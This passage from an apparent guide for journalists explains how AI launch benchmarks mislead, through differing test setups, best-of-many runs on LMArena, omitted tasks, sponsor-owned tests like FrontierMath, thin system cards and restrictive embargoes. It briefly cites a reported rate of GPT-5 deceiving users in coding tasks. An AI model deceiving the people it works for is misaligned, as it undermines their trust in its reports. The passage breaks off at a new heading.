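Differences in model version and computing budget probably explain most of the gap between the two scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed, because that would require running the December version under Epoch's conditions. The 25% was a real result, but a customer who bought access to o3 in April 2025 could not expect to match it.

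The gap was even larger for o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first try when it could run Python code, while Epoch measured 11%. Both were single-try scores, so the number of tries can't explain the gap. A late change to the model is also unlikely to explain it, because OpenAI published the 32% on the day it released o3-mini. Epoch's score is close to the 9% that OpenAI got without Python, but Epoch also let models run Python code. The remaining possible explanations are the details of the setup, the computing budget and the choice of problems, which makes it more likely that these also contributed to the gap for o3.

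### Which of Astra's scores measures the model?

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people took when they first played. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

ARC Prize now tests some models in two ways. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's maker designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

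The scores below come from ARC Prize, Faisal's report on the foundation's December results, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is well above the standard score, so it presumably came from an adapted run.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
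| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best argument for the standard score is that it compares models under the same conditions. If each company brings its own software, a reader cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better software. ARC Prize also believes that a general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. People can also read those notes, whereas the adapted setup relies on reasoning that even ARC Prize cannot see.

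OpenAI defends the adapted score by arguing that every benchmark measures a model together with the technical setup around it. The setup in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% discarded the model's reasoning after each action, which few customers would choose to do. The same interface can also handicap some models more than others. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers general settings fair if they were not developed for the benchmark and every customer can use them, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out software built specifically to solve the benchmark.

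GPT-6 Astra's best run on the adapted setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup. For this test, keeping track of earlier work evidently mattered more than reasoning at length about each move.

The 100% score is more useful to a business that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own features, while the 70.3% score is better for a forecaster comparing companies. Fable leads by 11 points on the standard setup but trails by 2 on the adapted one, where the best models are already close to the maximum score. Both scores depend partly on the software around the model, because a model can't play the games without it.

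The most misleading comparison mixed the two setups. After the September launch, news outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The Next Web admitted that its own coverage had done this. ARC Prize's results page also lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points on the standard setup and, if OpenAI's test of Sol is comparable, about 62 on the adapted one. The software alone does not explain Astra's score, because similar software had raised Sol's only to 38.3%.

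A company can also pick the best of several runs. The Next Web reported that the draft OpenAI sent to reporters before the September launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, but the published post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize had run the adapted setup at six effort levels. Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum and 99.9% two levels lower, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The difference is too small to matter here, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. When competing models have closer scores, choosing the best of six runs could change which one ranks first.

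OpenAI also changed five other figures in its launch post after publication. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that versions, settings and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. Chen proposed requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. That would let outsiders distinguish benchmaxxing from innocent last-minute changes more often.

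### How often the details are missing

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how well people document test results. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators and policy staff to decide which details a reader needs. They then combined 101,955 results from several public sources, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026.

For a simple test, they looked for only two settings that someone would need to repeat it: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and type of score. The plan and limits were missing for every multistep test.

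Developers documented their results less completely than outsiders did. In 180 cases where a model's developer and someone else had both reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. Outsiders still left most of the settings blank, so readers may not be able to repeat a third-party result.

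These figures may make reporting look worse than it is. The collection is incomplete, and a company may have described a setting in a long document that nobody entered into the database. Some reasoning models also don't let users choose a temperature. But the study checked for only two settings, and a result that included both could still lack the exact prompt, the tools or the number of tries.

Reuel and Hardy found a similar gap in GPT-6 Astra's system card. They said OpenAI had not even given the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, a reader can't calculate the sampling error.

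For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely compare two measurements. Where several parties had reported on a pair, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower count of 181 groups of scores in which different organisations had used the same metric, 94 groups (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

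The second figure is the better guide to what happens when outsiders can compare scores directly, but it comes from a small and unusual part of the collection, so it does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong. The threshold also ignores sampling error, which alone can produce a five-point difference on a small test.

Some of the differences were too large for that. Published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

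### The minimum for comparing two scores

A reader who wants to compare two scores should find out six things about each:

- Who ran the test?
- Which version of the model did they use, at what effort setting, and can customers use it?
- How many tries did the model get, and how did the testers choose the answer that counted?
- What prompts, tools and memory did it have?
- Which questions did it answer, and how many?
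- How did the testers grade the answers, including unfinished ones?

The first question also applies to competitors' scores in a company's launch post. OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra first listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI later changed it to 78%, then to 83%. A reporter who saw only the 78% figure would have thought Fable was weaker than OpenAI later reported.

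If the answers match, the reader still has to allow for chance. When two models each answer n different questions and score near 50%, a gap smaller than about 1.4 divided by the square root of n could easily be due to chance. That is 14 percentage points on 100 questions, 8 on 300 and a little over 4 on 1,000. A smaller gap can be enough if both models answered the same questions and the reader can compare their results question by question.

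If the answers differ or the company won't give them, a reporter can still publish the scores without ranking the models. For example, a reporter could write "GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup," which is short enough for a news story and gives readers more information than either number alone.

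## Checking which results the company left out

A launch table can mislead even if every score in it is accurate, because the company chose which scores to include. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of beating the other on any benchmark. If one model's company runs both on 20 independent benchmarks, its model has about an 87% chance of winning at least eight. Real benchmarks overlap, so the exact figure would differ. The company can then publish only eight of its wins, and readers will see its model ahead in every row. Checking the version, tools and number of tries behind each score would find nothing wrong.

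### Benchmarks, rivals and borrowed scores

A company can make a weak model look strong by reporting only tests that are too easy to separate it from better ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares published scores for Indian models with those for four leading models from elsewhere. Sarvam-105B, from Sarvam AI, scored 90.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98.6% on the mathematics test MATH-500. Those two scores alone could make it look like a frontier model, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, it scored 11.2% with tools, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. Sarvam AI reported results on more kinds of test than the other Indian developers, so readers could see how far behind its model was.

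Companies also choose which rival models to compare with their own. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that the largest, Behemoth, beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta left out Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available. The omission was defensible because Meta was comparing models that answer without a long stage of written reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons first. The comparison could help a researcher studying training methods, but a customer looking for the best model also needed Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Nobody outside Meta could check Behemoth's results either, because the model was still in training.

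A report's scores for rival models may come from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only 8 of the 40 teams reran the rival models under one setup, and 22 copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports. Eight reports included at least one test by a third party.

Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotations were real, but no person has checked the coding. The first two models agreed well on these three counts, so the counts are probably about right. They don't cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's closed models, and the sample goes back to 2020. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which are probably documented even less well.

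Copying can favour either side. If a rival published its score from an elaborate setup, copying that score may favour the rival. If the company reruns the rival's model, it has little reason to spend weeks getting the best results from that model. Türkoğlu proposes that companies rerun the rivals under one setup and mark any scores they copied, so that readers at least know which ones to distrust. The team behind Mistral 7B, a small French model, reran every rival with its own software, so this is feasible when the rival models are available.

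### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Meta announced that Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model, had scored 1417, which put it in second place. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

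Testers soon found that the downloaded model performed differently from the one on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, with prompts and answers. These showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, that version fell from second to fifth. LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd.

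LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. But LMArena's rules did not forbid customised models, and Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name on the site, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. Meta had therefore disclosed enough to defend each of its statements, though few readers of the launch post would have understood that the score came from a model they could not get.

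Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the uneven results on services that had not yet set the models up properly. At least some early outside scores were too low. When Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", the smaller Scout model rose from 36 to 43 points on its index and Maverick gained one point.

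In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving to start another company and had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remark is weak evidence about what the team did on any particular test, and Meta's own post is better evidence about LMArena.

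The affair made Meta's later results harder to believe. When Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the new model seemed to put the company back in the race "if the benchmark results hold up" in independent tests, and reminded readers of Llama 4.

Some people also judged the released Maverick too harshly. Fortune recalled that critics had widely panned Llama 4 as a dud, but Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists Maverick as 15th of the 101 models the group tracked at the time. LMArena rankings are also a poor guide to usefulness. They put the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many programmers preferred.

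### How much a company gains by choosing the best of 27

In late April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested at least 27 unreleased variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4, plus another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that read images. Google had ten private variants on the main site between January and March 2025, while academic groups had none. The abstract of the version accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, still gives the figure of 27 but now attributes those variants to "one provider".

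A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score will, on average, report a score that is too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the variant's true strength plus some luck, and the company picks the luckiest. With 27 equally good variants, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value.

If a model wins about half its votes, the standard error of its win rate after n votes is 0.5 divided by the square root of n. Near a 50% win rate, each extra percentage point of wins adds about 7 points on LMArena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 350 divided by the square root of n. After 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 variants would gain about 13 points from luck. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes. Few users would notice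 that difference, but scores on the site are close enough that it can move a model up several places.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the site with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. Both sides are right, because a 17-point gap is ordinary noise at that number of votes, and that noise was enough to separate the copies by several places.

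The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that seems to come from LMArena, objects that these figures depend entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each. The calculation above would give 14, so LMArena's estimate looks much closer to the truth when luck is the only source of the gain.

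The gain from picking the luckiest variant also shrinks as new votes come in. If a company picks a variant after 2,000 votes and the released model then receives 2,000 new ones, luck inflates the average of all 4,000 by only half as much. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until those new votes arrived. But by then most of the launch coverage has appeared.

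Choosing the best variant is partly legitimate when variants differ in quality, as they usually do. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a good defence if the company releases the model it picked and voters' tastes match what customers need. Meta did not release the variant behind its score. Maverick's fall to 32nd place was almost certainly too large for luck to explain, so most of it probably came from tuning the experimental version for the voters.

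Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes on the site, and they write that the study grew out of their frustration there. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The critics mainly recommend that LMArena publish the score of every variant a company submits, and that recommendation does not depend on who is right. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote on each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores, which would let readers estimate how much luck contributed to the model's score.

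### Missing questions and misleading bars

A company can also leave out part of a benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just above the 74.5% Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier. The benchmark has 500 tasks, but OpenAI used only the 477 it had confirmed would run on its own computers. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been 71.5%. To match Claude's score on the full set, it would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23, a slightly lower success rate than it had on the rest, so the two models were roughly tied. OpenAI disclosed the smaller set in a note and had used it for earlier models too, so it probably didn't choose the tasks to beat Claude.

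Two charts at the same launch were wrong. In one, the bar for GPT-5's score without reasoning (52.8%) was taller than the bar for the older o3's score (69.1%), which was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o's (30.8%). Sam Altman called this a "mega chart screwup". The other chart gave GPT-5's rate of deception in coding tasks as 50.0%, although the correct figure in OpenAI's launch post was 16.5%. That error made GPT-5 look worse, which suggests carelessness more than deceit.

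A correctly drawn chart can mislead too. If the vertical axis starts at 65%, the bar for a score of 75% is twice as tall as the bar for 70%. Reading the printed numbers instead of the bars solves both problems.

### Who owns the test

The company that pays for a benchmark may see the questions before its rivals do. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and later announced that o3 had scored 25% on it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owns these problems and can see all of them, along with all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

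Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship, and Epoch says it asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3, in a footnote to the fifth revision of Epoch's paper. In the footnote, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

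Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that "we should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership from the start.

OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which was not yet finished. For several weeks, readers saw OpenAI's record score on a supposedly independent test without knowing that OpenAI owned the test.

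Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes too far, because they offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and there is some evidence against it. The released o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it four months later. A model that had memorised most of the solutions should have done much better, even in a smaller and cheaper version.

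But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, because its staff can learn which kinds of problem to practise and which settings work best. Singh and colleagues tested how much training on similar material helps on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts that resemble LMArena's. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and does not represent its live votes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a company would gain on the site itself. It still shows that practising on similar questions can raise a score a great deal. The same training did little for the other tasks the researchers checked.

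A held-out set helps detect this, though 50 problems are not many. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, and the held-out ones are equally hard, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. A 10-point gap could easily be chance, but a 20-point gap would be a serious warning. Outsiders who see a record score on a new benchmark should ask who paid for the benchmark, who has seen the questions and answers, and how the model did on the ones its developer had not seen.

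### What system cards leave out

A low score on a safety test can make a model look good. A model that refuses to answer questions about dangerous viruses will score badly on a virology test, even if it could answer them correctly. If the company reports only that score, the model will seem less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who found a way around the refusals.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. For each test, their checklist asks the company to answer questions like these:

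- What threat is the test about, and what result would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability?
- How many questions are there, how did the testers grade them, and what does one look like?
- Which exact version did they test, which safeguards were on, and how did they try to get the best performance from it?
- What were the average and best scores, how uncertain are they, and how many times did the testers run the test?
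- How well did people do on the same test, or what else can readers compare the score with?

The standard also calls for companies to report what they concluded from all their tests together, what evidence would have proved that conclusion wrong, how long their staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The time matters because a company that gets its results the day before release can hardly act on them.

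OpenAI's system card for o3 reports results on a published biology test that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but a reader who does not know about them may compare the score with older scores from the easier version.

Some details could help an attacker, so a company may have good reason not to publish them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company instead show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the system card. Readers then don't have to rely only on the company's account, though they still can't check the details themselves.

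STREAM's checklist covers the tests that a company reports, but a company can complete it without listing the tests it ran and did not report. It could answer every question about five tests with reassuring results and leave out a sixth with worrying results. The easiest way to notice an omission is to compare a new system card with the previous one. If a test has disappeared, or the company now reports results only for the model with its safeguards on, a reporter can ask why.

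### When a missing score is innocent

Companies also drop benchmarks for good reasons. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 because it "is increasingly contaminated". A benchmark is contaminated when models have been trained on its questions or answers. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead.

Outsiders could not inspect the training data, but OpenAI's explanation was credible. Contamination affected its rivals' scores as well as its own, and the audit by Wang and colleagues found that flawed tasks had distorted scores on the same benchmark. Dropping the benchmark also hid little, because its tasks were public and outsiders kept running them. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song et al., 2026) reports that the best score rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. At 97%, the test could no longer separate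 the best models, so any company could reasonably leave it out.

Some gaps are hard to notice because every company has them. Hamblin, Song and colleagues looked at all 26 software engineering benchmarks that companies used in 39 flagship releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, the model receives a description of what to build, and the test checks only whether its code does that. The other two also check code against its intended behaviour. None tests whether a model can decide what should be built, which is often the hardest part of the work.

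The researchers tested this with real design proposals and expert reviewers' criticisms of them. The best of 23 AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the experts' criticisms were missed by every agent. The score may understate an agent's ability, since it gives no credit for valid criticisms that the experts did not make. The researchers also had a new benchmark to promote. Still, an investor who saw 97% on SWE-bench Verified and expected AI to replace software engineers could not have learned about this weakness from the launch tables. The companies had probably not hidden anything, because few such tests existed.

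Agarwal and Jain point out that "not reported" can mean that a company did not run a test, ran it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant. They could not tell which explanation applied using public records alone. Outsiders can do somewhat better by asking the company and comparing its explanation with what else they know.

| The company's explanation | What supports it | What counts against it |
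|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy now | Several rivals score near the maximum and have dropped it too | The company's last model was far from the maximum |
| The test is flawed or contaminated | The company published examples of the problem before the launch | The company still advertises an older model's score on it |
| There was no time to run it | The score appears within a few weeks | The company ran slower and more expensive tests |
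| Publishing the result would help attackers | An outside body has seen it and confirms this | The company published the same result for its last model |
| The test does not apply to this model | The model lacks the feature, such as reading images | The company advertises that feature |

An analyst can find the gaps by listing every benchmark used in the company's previous launch, in its main rivals' latest launches and by the regular outside testers, then marking which ones the new table lacks. A few missing benchmarks mean little. If a rival leads on most of the missing ones, the company probably chose its benchmarks to make its own model look best.

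A company that replaces a test should also publish its previous model's score on the new one. Otherwise outsiders can't tell how much the new model has improved, and forecasters have to start a new data series with a single point. Reporters can ask for that score before the launch, when the company may still have time to run the test.

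## Deciding whether to accept an embargo or early access

A reporter can question a launch table before the launch only if the company shares it early, usually under an embargo. The reporter gets time to read and ask questions, and in return promises not to publish before a set hour. Whether to accept depends mostly on what else the reporter has to promise.

### Four kinds of agreement

An embargo requires consent, so a company can't impose one by writing "embargoed until Thursday" at the top of an unsolicited email, although many reporters would wait anyway to stay on the mailing list. An embargo is usually an informal promise, and someone who breaks it risks losing future invitations. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, so breaking it can lead to a lawsuit, and it may restrict much more than the date of publication.

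| Arrangement | What the outsider promises | What the outsider can usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | To publish nothing before a set time | Consult experts who accept the same embargo, and publish any opinion afterwards |
| NDA | To keep certain information secret, sometimes with no end date | Only what the contract allows |
| Briefing on background | Not to name the person who spoke | Publish at once, unless there is also an embargo |
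| Paid preview | To give time, and sometimes appear in a video, for money or travel | Publish an honest verdict, unless the contract restricts it |

Newsrooms use "on background" in slightly different ways, so a reporter should settle what it means before the conversation starts. Companies also combine these arrangements. Simon Willison, an independent developer who tests models, discloses on his blog, in *About me*, that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral frequently invite him to preview new products, "often under NDA or subject to an embargo", and often give him free use of their models.

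### What each side gains

Science reporters adopted embargoes in the 1920s. Vincent Kiernan, who wrote a book on the subject, told Charles Seife for Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* that journalists asked for embargoes and had to persuade the scientists. If everyone publishes at the same moment, a reporter can spend several days on a paper without worrying that a rival will publish first. RealClimate (2012), a blog by climate scientists, judged that embargoes improved press stories on the whole because reporters had time to talk to more people. Even Megan McArdle, a columnist who called one kind of embargo "scurrilous", considered the ordinary kind reasonable and beneficial to the public, according to Physics Today (2016).

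An embargo that gives a reporter two days' notice leaves time to read a long system card, compare its tests with those in the previous one and ask a specialist about the results. If the notice is only an hour, the reporter can do little more than rewrite the launch post, and the embargo mainly benefits the company.

An embargo gives the company control over timing and a burst of simultaneous coverage. Twelve articles published in the same minute can look like twelve confirmations, even if they all rest on one briefing. The company also decides who gets the news early. In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology told only a dozen reporters in advance about evidence for a ninth planet. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained that other reporters on deadline had no chance to speak to the researchers, find independent views or digest the paper. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint when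 enthusiasts but not skeptics got an early look at GPT-6 Astra.

Reporters who fear exclusion may accept terms they would otherwise reject. When the US Food and Drug Administration offered National Public Radio a briefing in April 2014, its reporter replied that his editors were uncomfortable with one condition. The agency refused to change it, and he attended anyway.

### When an embargo forbids outside comment

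That condition barred reporters from asking anyone outside the agency for comment before the embargo ended. Journalists call this a close-hold embargo. The FDA had tried it in 2011, and an association of health journalists objected. The agency then adopted a written policy that let reporters show embargoed material to outsiders who agreed to keep it secret. Seife obtained documents showing that the FDA later broke this policy at least twice.

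In the first case, the FDA briefed ten reporters in February 2014 about an advertising campaign. Its plan described the briefing as "an opportunity to shape the news stories". All but one of the invited outlets published the next day. Only NPR, which published hours after the others, and CNN, in a midday update, included any reaction from outside the agency. None of the outlets told readers about the restriction.

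The second briefing, in April, concerned new rules for electronic cigarettes. Tobacco companies thought the rules too strict and anti-smoking groups thought them too weak, but the first Associated Press story quoted only two FDA officials. Only The New York Times told readers that the agency had forbidden reporters to talk to industry or health groups. An FDA official complained to the Times reporter about the "swipe", and the reporter apologised. MercatorNet later reported that the agency had promised to stop using close-hold embargoes, but in a follow-up by Scientific American, FDA staff still presented them as a benefit to journalists.

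A study published in September 2012 is even clearer evidence of harm, because outside experts could quickly see its flaws. Gilles-Eric Séralini of the University of Caen and his colleagues reported that rats fed genetically modified maize developed more tumours and died earlier. Reporters who wanted the paper early had to sign a confidentiality agreement that barred them from discussing it with other scientists. According to *Hyped Genetically Modified Maize Study Faces Growing Scrutiny*, a Nature article reprinted in Scientific American, a reporter who broke the agreement could be liable for the cost of the study, "several million euros".

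The researchers used ten rats of each sex in each group, while international guidelines recommend at least 50 for a two-year cancer study. They also chose a breed that often develops tumours anyway. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that the tumour findings were probably due to chance. A toxicologist could have told a reporter much of this in one phone call.

CJR's *Press digs into anti-GMO study* (2012) compared coverage of the study. Agence France-Presse and Reuters apparently accepted the embargo terms, and their early stories were among the weakest in the mainstream press, though they included some criticism. The BBC refused to sign. Other outlets published detailed criticism soon after the embargo ended, so the embargo delayed scrutiny only briefly. But the first stories had already spread, and France's prime minister ordered a review of the research. In *From Darwinius to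 GMOs*, Zimmer (2012) complained that outside experts had been slow to respond partly because reporters couldn't show them the paper.

A source can do similar damage by choosing which experts reporters can consult. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics let reporters discuss an apparent discovery of gravitational waves only with scientists who had already seen the papers. The center's list of these scientists included theorists but no experimentalists. The signal turned out to come from cosmic dust. An experimentalist might not have found the error in a few days, but would have been more likely to find it than the theorists.

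These cases were picked by critics, so they don't show how often embargoes do harm, but they do show that the term to worry about is a ban on outside comment. A delay gives reporters time to check a claim, and the ban prevents them from using that time. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a rule against showing its answers to a mathematician or a security researcher before launch.

### The race to announce an Olympiad medal

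The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold. On 19 July, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the problems under the same time limits and without tools. It scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Google announced the same score two days later. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the organisers had certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered the competition.

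People involved gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked for. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Mikhail Samin, who accused OpenAI of putting publicity ahead of the students, said that companies that cooperated with the organisers met them on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

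OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had not been part of any such agreement. About two months earlier, it had declined the organisers' invitation to a version of the contest that used computer-checkable proofs. Brown said no one had offered it the ordinary version. Before publishing, he spoke to a board member, who asked him only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and OpenAI did so.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI seems to have kept the only promise it made, and it avoided a longer wait because it had not joined the companies that agreed to wait longer. A person involved in the cooperation thought OpenAI could have joined if it had asked.

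If the 28 July date is right, Google published a week ahead of it. Hassabis wrote that Google had "now been given permission". The organisers probably saw little point in holding Google back once OpenAI had announced, though he did not say so. Google had waited for the official grading and lost much of the attention to OpenAI, which had not waited. Reporters who keep an embargo run the same risk, so they should ask in advance whether they may publish if someone else does so first.

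OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to grade the proofs, and they agreed on every score. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reported an objection from Thang Luong of Google DeepMind that the graders had not used the official marking guidelines. It also mentioned the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. The guidelines mattered because losing a single point would have turned gold into silver. However, OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined both companies' solutions and described them as free of logical gaps. It was reasonable to doubt OpenAI's score because the company had arranged its own grading, but the score was probably correct.

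Correct proofs don't show how a model produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students who could barely win bronze might win gold if they had several days, worked as a team or handed in only the best of six attempts. A team leader could also withdraw silently if nobody succeeded. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. Official grading could not establish all the conditions behind Google's result either. Google said its model had explored several solutions in parallel and had received a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about Olympiad problems.

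Epoch AI also asked how much the medals showed about progress and answered "not much". It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 an older, specialised Google system had solved one rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could hardly reveal a new ability. The improvement was in reliability, because each model had only one submission per problem and made no mistakes on five of them.

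This judgment applied to one unlucky set of problems. A reader who concluded from it that AI had stopped improving at mathematics would have been badly wrong, as GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score showed a year later.

A reporter on 19 July had no embargoed material and no access to the model, but could still have accurately written, "OpenAI says an unreleased model reached the gold-medal threshold. Graders chosen by the company checked the model's proofs, which are public, but the organisers have not checked them." A call to the organisers might also have revealed that other companies were waiting.

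### OpenAI's filmed preview of GPT-5

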